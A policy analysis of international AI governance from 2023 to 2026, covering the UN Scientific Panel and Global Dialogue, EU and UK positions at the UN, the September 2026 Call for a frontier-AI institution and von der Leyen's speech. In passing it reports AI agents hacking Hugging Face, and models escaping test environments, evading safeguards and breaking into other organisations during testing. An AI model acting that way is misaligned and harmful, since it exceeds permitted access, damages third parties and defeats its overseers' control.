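| Output | A full assessment every six or seven years | Interim report in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026 | Preliminary report and first brief in 2026, first annual report due in 2027 |

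### How much of the proposal exists?

The UN Panel is closer than the International AI Safety Report to the body von der Leyen described in September 2023. It covers benefits as well as risks, its members come from every region, and it has the UN's authority, which she had expected to come last. The International AI Safety Report came two years earlier and showed that experts could assess AI every year if governments gave up the right to approve the text. Together they provide the knowledge she asked for, to the extent that companies make it available.

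There is no sign yet of the "fast and globally coordinated response". The Panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue, which meets for at most two days a year, and the Dialogue's co-chairs then write a summary. No government has to reply to the Panel's findings or act on them. Governments don't have to act on the IPCC's reports either, but climate negotiators have a treaty and a yearly conference where they can use them. AI has no equivalent, so a better panel would not by itself have produced a coordinated response.

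The Bletchley list is further from completion. Neither body has its own supercomputers or tests models, so the scientists still lack the independent means of evaluation that she wanted. The International Network is working on shared test methods, which its members may adopt or ignore. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, but there is no worldwide duty to report. In September 2026, the UN Panel was still recommending aviation's practices of incident reporting and outside scrutiny. The nearest thing to an alert system is the Panel's brief on Hugging Face, which came more than two months after the attack.

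The Panel's future is also uncertain. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, expects the first annual report to inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms in the session that opens that September, when it will probably have only one full report to judge.

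## What have the EU and the UK argued for at the United Nations?

At the United Nations, neither the EU nor Britain has argued for an AI agency. In the General Assembly, the EU has argued for an independent panel of scientists, a discussion open to companies and campaigners as well as governments, and respect for human rights. Britain has made its most prominent speeches on AI in the Security Council, where it has a permanent seat. The UN created two bodies for AI in this period, but neither has power over states or companies.

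| Date | Occasion | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First Security Council meeting on AI | Speeches | None |
| September 2024 | Report of the UN advisory body | Seven recommendations, but no agency | None, because experts wrote it |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | A promise to create a panel and a dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Terms for the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
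| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel | 40 members | 117 to 2 |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva | A summary by the co-chairs | None |
| September 2026 | Security Council briefing on frontier AI | Speeches | None |

### Britain's meeting of July 2023

Britain held the Security Council's presidency, which rotates monthly, in July 2023 and used it to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July. Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2023) described the meeting as a signature event of the British presidency. Britain invited UN Secretary-General António Guterres to speak, along with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

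As with Sunak's watchdog, the press expected a lot. PassBlue titled a 2023 article *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, but James Kariuki, the British diplomat it interviewed, described the aim as "a serious discussion".

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some governments for a UN body on AI and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, did not take up the suggestion in *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*. He said that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and that Britain's approach would build on existing efforts. He named eight, including the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Council of Europe and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology.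 His only new proposal was the summit Britain was planning for the autumn.

This matched the caution Sunak had shown in front of MPs two weeks earlier. Cleverly did say that countries urgently needed to shape the "global governance of transformative technologies", a phrase the United States later treated as a threat.

Founding an agency through the Security Council would have been difficult in any case. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The country chairing the Council can choose the subject and the guests but do little more. China's representative asked countries to put ethics first, according to the UN's summary of the meeting.

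Britain continued to speak about AI at the Security Council under both Conservative and Labour governments. Later in 2023, Mungo Woodifield delivered Britain's statement, *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, at an informal Council meeting on AI and disinformation that the United Arab Emirates and Albania had called. In December 2024, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another meeting on AI. Kariuki thanked him in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* for American leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed that March. Britain could still treat the United States as a partner in this work at the UN, but within a year and a half that had become much harder.

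### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

In October 2023 Guterres appointed 39 experts to advise him on governing AI. Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, co-chaired the group with James Manyika of Google, and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall was a member. Members served as individuals, so the group's conclusions do not show the positions of the Spanish or British governments.

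The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but did not recommend one for the time being. It said governments might need such an agency if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. The group instead recommended seven lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat.

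This was the UN's fullest consideration of an agency, and it left the question open. Nobody at the UN has the job of deciding whether the events of 2026 have met the experts' condition, though some people would say they have. The Scientific Panel can describe the risks, but its terms forbid it to prescribe policy.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, a few days after the report appeared. The Compact is annexed to the Pact for the Future, and Sweden and Zambia led its negotiations. In it, governments promised to establish a scientific panel on AI within the UN and to start a global dialogue on AI governance, two of the advisory body's recommendations. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* sets out these commitments.

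The Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote, so Britain and all 27 EU members accepted them along with the United States and China. The only vote that day was on a late Russian amendment about interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it.

David Lammy, then foreign secretary, gave Britain's statement, *A reformed multilateral system for peace and prosperity*, at the summit where leaders adopted the Compact. He quoted his predecessor Ernest Bevin, who had said in 1945 that "our eyes should be fixed upon the United Nations". This put the new Labour government on record as supporting the UN in general. The Compact did not settle how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what the dialogue would produce.

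### Five drafts in New York

Those details took seven months to negotiate. The President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks, which began in January 2025. According to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), member states went through the first draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, and four revised drafts followed.

Ambassadors in this role run the meetings, write each draft and look for wording that everyone can accept. On 4 June the two ambassadors sent delegations a second revision. In the accompanying letter (UN, 2025), they said they had combined governments' edits with "bridging proposals" on points where governments still disagreed. Facilitators have some influence over the compromise they write, but one who pushes their own side's policy soon loses everyone else's trust. A Spaniard's help in writing the drafts therefore does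 not make them EU texts. The same applies to Sweden's role in the Compact.

The talks were informal, and the drafts show what changed more clearly than who wanted each change. Several changes affected whether the new bodies could ever grow into an agency.

One concerned the Panel's task. In the first draft, the Panel would have assessed AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, and would have worked on "identifying capacity building gaps and model biases". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) quoted this wording in its comments on the draft. Finding biases in a model could well have meant testing it. The final text removed that possibility by limiting the Panel to "synthesising and analysing existing research", according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital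 policy. The change kept the Panel's role close to the IPCC's and far from AISI's.

Governments also changed their minds about who should choose the scientists. The first draft proposed a committee of 20 experts whom the Secretary-General would appoint, alongside a larger committee of 40, according to Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In May the facilitators replaced this with a single panel of 40 and an appointment committee. Member states and the Secretary-General would each have supplied half of the committee's 20 members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In the final version, the Secretary-General recommends the 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them. This gave the Panel a stronger mandate but also let every government object in public.

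The limit to civilian AI appeared explicitly in the third revision, on 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In the fourth revision, which the UN (2025) published in July, the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue were "limited to the non-military domain". The restriction suited the EU, whose AI Act also excludes military uses, but it would have suited every government with a military AI programme, including Britain's.

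*The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), published by Spain's foreign ministry, stressed that the General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, which means that no government, including that of the United States, asked for a vote.

### From a resolution to "common understandings"

The drafts also show how governments weakened the one clause that might have led to further negotiations on AI.

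The facilitators initially expected little from the Dialogue. In February 2025 they wrote the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which drew together what governments had said in two rounds of talks. CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) explained that the UN paper proposed a yearly meeting with non-binding outputs. By June the draft had become more ambitious.

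| Version | What governments would agree on | Who would lead the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Third revision, 24 June 2025 | A separate resolution on AI governance | Two specially appointed ambassadors |
| Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | A declaration on priorities for AI governance | The ambassadors leading the Compact's 2027 review |
| Final text, 26 August 2025 | "Common understandings" on those priorities | The co-chairs of the second Dialogue |

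The third revision would have required governments to prepare a General Assembly resolution on AI governance before they reviewed the Compact in 2027. The resolution would not have been legally binding, but all 193 members would have had to take a position on it, and any of them could have proposed language about an agency. CADE says this idea was contentious but does not name the governments that opposed it.

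Three weeks later, the facilitators removed the mention of a resolution from paragraph 8. Governments would instead negotiate a "declaration reflecting common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identified the rewritten paragraph as the new draft's main substantive change.

In their letter of 17 July, ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed the draft under a silence procedure, so the text would stand unless a government objected by one o'clock the following afternoon. At least one government presumably objected, because the text the Assembly adopted in August was weaker.

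The final version of the resolution has no declaration. After the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, its co-chairs are to hold consultations so that governments can "agree on common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". These will feed into the review of the Compact and into "further discussions". The change from negotiations to consultations matters because consultations can end in a vague summary, or in nothing, without being considered a failure. The resolution does not say what form a common understanding takes, so it could be just two paragraphs at the end of a chair's report.

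The United States is an obvious suspect, given what it has since said about global governance, but there is no proof, and other governments also dislike UN rules on technology. The EU's role is also unclear. Its requests in 2026 suggest it would have been comfortable with a stronger text. But it can't have thought the loss very serious, because it welcomed the outcome warmly. At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, read a statement in which the EU (2025) thanked Spain and Costa Rica for their leadership and presented the two new bodies as fulfilling a promise.

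### The vote on the scientists

The consensus lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved Guterres's list of experts by 117 votes to 2, over American objections (Digital Watch). Guterres called the decision "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI" (AP, 2026).

Only the United States and one other country voted against the list of scientists. America's allies, including nearly all of Europe, either supported the list or stayed out of the vote. The British government did not help the United States build an opposition, which is useful evidence against the claim, made by sceptics after the Paris summit, that British policy on AI now followed America's. However, supporting the list did not oblige Britain to do anything, and the list included a British expert.

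The vote also shows that the Assembly could set up a body that the United States disliked. It could appoint 40 scientists over American objections because they needed nothing from the American government. An agency would be different because its inspectors would need access to American data centres.

### What the EU wanted from Geneva

The EU put considerable effort into the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EU diplomats made statements for all 27 members throughout the spring, and these are the best guide to what the EU wants from the UN.

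On 8 April the EU (2026) told the General Assembly that it was of the "utmost importance to avoid further fragmentation" of AI governance. It said the Dialogue should bring existing initiatives together and should not copy the usual UN meeting in which ministers read out speeches. The draft programme had more than a day of plenary sessions, and the EU wanted to give more of that time to sessions open to companies, researchers and campaigners. It also complained that two sessions largely overlapped because both dealt with the compatibility of different countries' rules.

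The EU also asked for a longer title for the human rights theme, one of the four for discussion. The new title would begin with "Respect for human rights" and call for a responsible, accountable, transparent and human-centric approach to AI throughout its life cycle. On 14 May, the EU (2026) commented on each theme. At a preparatory meeting held by the International Telecommunication Union and Switzerland in Geneva, the EU's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* added that cooperation between New York and Geneva was key to the Dialogue's success. The two cities have different roles, since diplomats negotiate UN resolutions in New York and several of the UN's technical agencies are in Geneva.

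The April statement also contained the EU's most demanding request. It called for a follow-up mechanism that "tracks implementation of agreed principles", so that human rights commitments made in Geneva would lead to "measurable accountability at national level". Somebody would have had to collect information from governments and compare it with their promises. This is a very mild form of verification, similar to reviews in which states report on themselves. It would have covered governments' conduct on human rights rather than the abilities of AI models, but ICAO's audits of national regulators suggest that an agency could begin this way.

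The resolution gave the Dialogue no such task. The Dialogue's output was to be the co-chairs' summary, and the EU seems to have accepted this by July. Its statement that month, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), delivered by the senior Commission official Roberto Viola, did not repeat the request. It proposed to judge the Dialogue by the clarity it brought and by participants' willingness to keep working together, a test almost any meeting could pass.

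Viola began by saying that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago". He then raised concerns about children's safety, attacks on power grids, data centres' use of energy and water, financial instability, and artists and journalists whose work trains the systems that may replace them. Near the end, he said that recent events had shown the importance of sharing information quickly and preparing across borders. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was not one of these events, as it began four days after the meeting closed. Viola's remark came close to asking for incident reporting, one of an agency's functions, but he did not say who should report what to whom.

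The EU was more specific about the Scientific Panel. When the Panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, the EU (2026) asked them more than a dozen questions. It asked how the Panel would show disagreements between scientists in its report, and how it handled conflicts of interest, since many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The EU wanted safeguards to keep members' employers out of the Panel's internal discussions. It also proposed subjects for short briefs, including the environment, education, jobs, children, cybersecurity and the misuse of AI by "non-state actors".

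That list did not include the loss of human control over AI, except perhaps under the general heading of "recent developments". Three months later, the Panel chose it as the subject of its first brief. The omission is not a serious failing, since the EU drew up its list before the Hugging Face attack, but it suggests how far the EU's priorities at the UN were from the dangers that advocates of an agency usually have in mind.

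The EU accepted that the Panel "is not a regulatory body" and would not set or enforce rules. It asked how the Panel would tell governments when its findings clearly called for action. The EU could have answered part of this question by proposing a body with the power to act, but it did not.

British ministers faced similar questions in the Lords that June. A month before the Geneva meeting, the Bishop of Leicester asked for an assurance that Britain was pressing other countries for common standards to show where images and videos come from, according to Westminster Brief. Baroness Lloyd's defence of existing forums came in the same exchange.

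### September 2026: the Security Council returns to AI

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. France held the Security Council presidency that month and used it much as Britain had in 2023. On 23 September the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a briefing on the risks of frontier AI, the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable systems and the possible loss of control over them.

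Lammy had raised these dangers a year earlier. He was by then deputy prime minister, and told the Council in September 2025 that "superintelligence is on the horizon" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). The debate that day ranged from peacekeeping to autonomous weapons, and the UN's summary lists the military use of AI among the speakers' main worries.

France had to explain why AI safety was a matter for the Council, which deals with threats to peace. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This argument is stronger than it would have been in 2023 and does not depend on predictions about superintelligence. Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

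He spoke for France. Three other EU members, Denmark, Greece and Latvia, also had seats on the Security Council in 2026, and each speaks for itself there. Under the EU treaties, members on the Council are to coordinate and defend the Union's positions, but "without prejudice to their responsibilities" under the UN Charter. The EU therefore has much less of a voice in the Council than in the General Assembly.

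Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people, according to the British foreign ministry's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (FCDO, 2026). He asked for rigorous testing of frontier models and for a system of assurance, a way to establish that a model is safe enough to trust. He also said that governments should be able to see what AI companies were doing, and that countries should strengthen their defences against accidents and misuse.

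These requests partly overlap with an international agency's work, but Miliband did not propose that the UN do any of it. He described AISI as working "hand in glove" with the United States, although the White House had recently interrupted the institute's access to new American models. He said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, as Burnham had told the General Assembly the day before. Miliband did not mention the Scientific Panel, whose first brief had come out two days earlier, or the Global Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, spoke at the same meeting.

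Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the Council for more than Britain did. He called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification systems, and international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he wanted the Council and similar bodies to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise instead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported closer cooperation on regulation and emergencies. With the United States, a permanent member, firmly opposed, the Council had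 no prospect of creating anything to deal with the AI risks it was warned about.

### Did the EU's arguments help the case for an agency?

The EU's warnings about fragmentation were an argument against an international AI agency, since if too many bodies already discuss AI, another would seem to add to the problem. A supporter of an agency could respond that a single strong institution would replace several weak ones. The EU did not argue this in April, when it wanted the Dialogue to make existing initiatives compatible while leaving them in place. It had also supported the creation of two new bodies the year before, so its objection to duplication cannot be a fixed principle. The EU seems to apply it to bodies that might compete with its own rules or with work it already takes part in.

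Concern for human rights both helps and hinders the case for an international AI agency. It gave the EU its reason to ask for a follow-up mechanism, the nearest the EU came to proposing that anyone check compliance. But it also broadens the agenda to cover schools, courts, workplaces and the police, which an agency built to test frontier models could not supervise. Governments that resent criticism of their record on rights have an extra reason to oppose any UN body with powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors have had an easier time partly because their task is narrow.

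The EU's insistence on a role for companies, researchers and campaigners improved the discussion, since they know more about AI than most diplomats do. But only governments can negotiate a treaty, so moving time from plenary sessions to open discussion made the Dialogue more informative and slightly less suited to reaching agreements between states. The EU was probably still right to favour open discussion, because a day of prepared speeches would not have produced an agreement either.

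Its argument for the Panel's independence would help an agency most in the long run, because states are unlikely to accept inspections over a danger they do not believe in. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN's climate convention. An AI treaty might follow the Panel's reports in the same way, but it might also come too late to matter, which is why some people want to build the Panel and an agency at the same time.

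Leaving out military AI made the two UN bodies easier to create, but it would make an agency harder to run. IAEA inspectors check civilian nuclear material to find out whether a country is diverting it to weapons, so most of their work concerns the boundary between civilian and military use. The same frontier model can write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. If an agency could not ask about military uses, a government could easily evade it by declaring a project military.

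On balance, the EU and the UK argued for the milder functions and for putting off the others. When von der Leyen signed the September 2026 Call, two days before the Security Council met, she endorsed an international institution that the EU had not requested in its April, June or July statements to the UN.

### Where Britain differed

Britain shared the EU's preference for existing bodies. In July 2023 Cleverly listed them at length, and in June 2026 Lloyd defended them in the Lords. Britain and the EU both supported the Scientific Panel and accepted the weak final clause on common understandings, at least in that neither forced a vote.

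They disagreed more about where the work should happen. The EU wanted the UN at the centre, and its June statement promised support for multilateralism "with the UN at its core". Britain used the UN mainly to announce plans for other forums, namely the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the G20 presidency in 2026. It had good practical reasons for this, because a summit host or G20 president controls the invitations and the agenda, while in the General Assembly Britain is one of 193 members. The EU has no vote in the Assembly but speaks there on behalf of 27 countries that do.

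The subjects differed as well. Miliband spent most of his speech on testing, transparency and defences against misuse, and mentioned jobs and children briefly. In Geneva, Viola gave frontier AI a few sentences in a long statement about society, the economy and rights. Britain talks about testing because it has a testing institute and no AI law. The EU speaks more broadly because its law covers many uses of AI, and it presents that law as experience others can learn from.

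Britain therefore asked for things that an agency could do, but sought them outside the UN, the only organisation with nearly every state as a member. The EU wanted to keep the work within the UN but asked it to do very little of what an agency does.

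## What did the European Commission endorse in September 2026?

On 21 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen signed the September 2026 Call, in which 22 political leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution for frontier AI. She signed for the Commission alone, and she endorsed exploring the idea rather than any particular institution. Five days earlier she had told the European Parliament that frontier AI should develop more slowly, a demand that does not appear in the Call.

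### What the signatories asked for

The Call has fewer than 300 words. The signatories mention the benefits of AI, then warn that capable systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real computer systems without permission. They name no company, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* listed the likely cases: OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta had revealed that their own models had broken into other organisations during testing.

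The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Asking companies for mandatory testing is strange, because only a government can make a test mandatory, and the signatories did not promise any laws themselves. They may have meant that every developer should make testing a fixed step in its own procedures, or they may have expected governments to legislate later.

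Under the Call, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The EU is a regional organisation, so the Commission could start on this part without waiting for the UN.

UN member states are asked to create an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", and to build on existing international mechanisms. The EU is an observer at the UN, not a member, so von der Leyen was endorsing a task for national governments, including those of the EU's 27 members.

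| Function | What the Call contains | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Access to scientific capacity in all regions | Governments and regional organisations |
| Set standards | Common standards, and an institution able to set them | Governments and regional organisations, then the institution |
| Test or inspect | Tests before release, independent evaluation, and an institution to "enable verification" | Companies and evaluators, then the institution |
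| Share incident reports | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Governments and regional organisations |
| Convene states at a capability threshold | A meeting of states when a model crosses a threshold | The institution |
| Enforce | Nothing | Nobody |

"Enable verification" is weaker than "verify". The IAEA sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites, but an AI institution could enable verification just by approving test methods or accrediting national institutes such as AISI. The drafters probably chose the vaguer phrase so that leaders could sign whether or not they wanted inspectors.

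Some journalists missed this distinction. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, on the Swiss financial site cash.ch, reported that the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks. *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), published in France by ChannelNews, described a world regulatory body under the UN. The press also mistook von der Leyen's panel for a regulator in 2023. The mistake is smaller this time because the signatories did ask for some of the things a regulator does.

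Convening states when an AI model reaches a capability threshold is the most original part of the Call, because the IAEA and the other usual institutional models do not do this. It is also the least developed part. The signatories did not define a threshold, say who would measure it or suggest what states should decide when they met. States would also meet only after a model had passed the threshold, which might be too late if its developer had already released it. A lower threshold would give more warning but lead to more meetings about models that turn out to be harmless.

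The Call has no timetable, budget or membership rules, and it names no government to take the next step. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it is not binding, creates no agency and sets up no compulsory testing. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. The UN Scientific Panel, which has no power over anyone, still took 17 months from being promised to having its first members. A body that verifies compliance would be much harder to agree on, and leaders have only asked each other to explore it.

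UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the same day, in almost the same words as its text. His advisory body had put off the idea of an agency in 2024. The Call revives the idea but does not address whether that body's conditions have been met.

### Where Stubb and Støre went further

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call. Their own statements, in the Finnish press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), were bolder than the Call.

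Stubb dropped the word "explore". He encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have international bodies, in the plural, that could set standards, monitor their verification and convene states at certain thresholds. He said countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

Støre said the most advanced models had to be developed at a speed that let people keep control of them. This is close to asking for a slowdown, at least if development is already too fast, but the signatories as a group did not go that far. Støre also promised to promote the initiative during the UN's high-level week in New York.

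Støre, one of the Call's two initiators, also made the comparison with nuclear inspection. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that he likened the institution to the IAEA in an interview with the Norwegian news outlet VG, and said that warnings from people at AI companies prompted the initiative. The IAEA does not appear in the Call or in the Finnish press release, so leaders who signed the Call did not thereby endorse an "IAEA for AI".

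### Who signed

The launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, those of von der Leyen and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries. Finland has two signatories, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The totals in the press differ, partly because these numbers are easy to confuse. The Finnish press release gave the total as "22 leaders from 20 countries", including the Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government published a version on 22 September with 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or somebody may have counted Finland's two leaders separately.

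Austria may be the extra country. *KI außer Kontrolle*, on the Austrian news site Kosmo, reported that Austria had signed, although Austria is not on the Finnish launch list. If both reports are right, Austria joined within about a day.

France was not among the first signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned its absence in the headline, and ChannelNews reported on 24 September that France had still not signed. ChannelNews suggested that France might not oppose the idea, but might prefer to launch its own text. That looks more plausible in hindsight, because the French foreign minister had called for global governance of AI at the Security Council on 23 September, and in November Emmanuel Macron held the meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

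Eight of the EU's 27 members were on the launch list: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Denmark, Estonia and Latvia are neighbours and close partners of the two countries that launched the Call, so their support is unsurprising. Germany and Spain matter more because of their size, and both had already helped to pay for the UN Scientific Panel. They were the only two of the EU's five largest members to have signed, as France, Italy and Poland were not on the list. Of the four EU members on the Security Council, Denmark and Latvia were on the list but France and Greece were not.

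The eight member states have about 38 per cent of the EU's population, far short of what a qualified majority in the Council requires. The list of signatories at launch is a poor guide to how governments would vote, because some leaders who had not signed may have had too little time to consider the text, others may have preferred a different one, and the Call remained open for signature. Still, von der Leyen signed before most of the governments whose approval she would need for a treaty.

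### What her signature commits the EU to

Von der Leyen's signature on the Call places no duty on the EU or its member states. The Straits Times was using shorthand when it wrote that Singapore had joined "the EU" in the Call.

The Call probably did not need the Council's approval, unlike the Swiss text that the EU's Court of Justice considered in 2016. The Call is a public appeal by individual leaders and does not set out anything that the EU and another party have agreed to do for each other. But if the signatories later negotiated a joint plan for the institution, even a voluntary one, the Commission could well need the Council's approval.

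The signature matters more as a sign of what the Commission might propose. The Commission would normally have to start treaty negotiations, and its president has publicly supported exploring the idea. It would also be awkward for her diplomats to argue at the UN that a new institution would only add to the fragmentation in AI governance that the EU complained about in April.

Member states would still have to take the first steps at the UN because countries such as Finland and Germany, unlike the EU, can sponsor a General Assembly resolution on the institution and vote for it.

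### The speech of 16 September

Von der Leyen had explained her fears about frontier AI five days earlier, in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* gives the fullest account of what she said about AI. Her main argument was about hacking. She expected models now in development to enable attacks on a scale European leaders had never imagined, and thought hostile countries would soon have such models too.

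Her other worry was self-improving AI, meaning models that can help build more capable versions of themselves. She mentioned agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code, and said developers had been raising alarms since the Hugging Face incident. The chief executives of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was time to slow down and "pace the frontier". She argued that Europe should be as clear about this as the developers themselves.

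Her proposal was milder than these warnings. The Commission would bring together the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists the speech's pledges. The companies would therefore decide how fast to develop AI, and the EU would help them. She gave no date for the meeting.

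She also promised to work with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in the chamber as her guest and signed the Call the following week. She wanted to widen the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that would also cover AI, quantum technology and cyber security. The Commission's list of AI pledges does not include an international institution.

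Much of the passage was about putting AI to use. The Commission promised initiatives in November for health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, quoted von der Leyen as saying that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to gain the most from it. They saw this as a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

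This means Europe would lose less from a slowdown. The companies that would have to wait are mostly American, while European hospitals and factories could continue to adopt existing models. Her position is convenient for the EU, but that does not make her warnings wrong. She also said that Europe needed its own AI capabilities for national security, and more computing power. If Europe succeeded in building these, its developers would also start to lose something from a slowdown.

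The speech did not legally bind the EU either. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the EU treaties do not require a State of the Union address. The address comes from a 2010 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission, and is partly meant to let the Parliament hold the Commission to account for its priorities. Members can ask the Commission President what happened with the meeting with the laboratories. It will be harder to hold her to the Call, because she endorsed a request to other governments and no deadline applies.

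### Can the EU slow down an industry based elsewhere?

Members of the European Parliament had a mixed response to the speech, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Sceptics noted that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. The Parliament takes positions by voting on resolutions, so these reactions do not show whether it wants an international agency.

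The sceptics have a strong point, because von der Leyen can invite American executives to a meeting but cannot make them come or keep to anything they agree there. American officials and some technology executives were meanwhile arguing that a slowdown could give China an advantage. Companies may find it hard to slow down if their own government is pressing them to move faster.

Von der Leyen argued in her speech that the companies were asking for a slower pace, so Europe would be supporting them and would not have to force them. She also called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" and thought it gave Europe the standing to lead international work. Her argument about the companies is the weaker of the two, because it holds only while they continue to want a slowdown. AISI's voluntary tests also depend on companies' continued cooperation. The AI Act, by contrast, gives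 the EU legal powers over companies that want to sell to Europeans.

Other critics thought she was too close to the industry. Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied the "pace the frontier" rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "almost wholesale". The Commission's pledge to support "industry efforts" gives this complaint some support. If companies both describe the danger and choose the remedy, a government adds little beyond its approval. But a warning can be correct even if the company giving it stands to gain, and von der Leyen could point to incidents as well as executives' opinions.

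Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails. He accused the Commission of working with the technology industry to deregulate Europe's digital rules. Soares and Jahangir connect his remark to lobbying over the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI rules. The Commission will find it harder to persuade other countries to accept strict rules while it is loosening its own.

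Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, welcomed her directness but thought she had left out clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. The Call partly addressed the first two. Its signatories asked for independent evaluation and capability thresholds, but left the thresholds blank. It did not address the third. States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but nobody has said what Europe would propose there.

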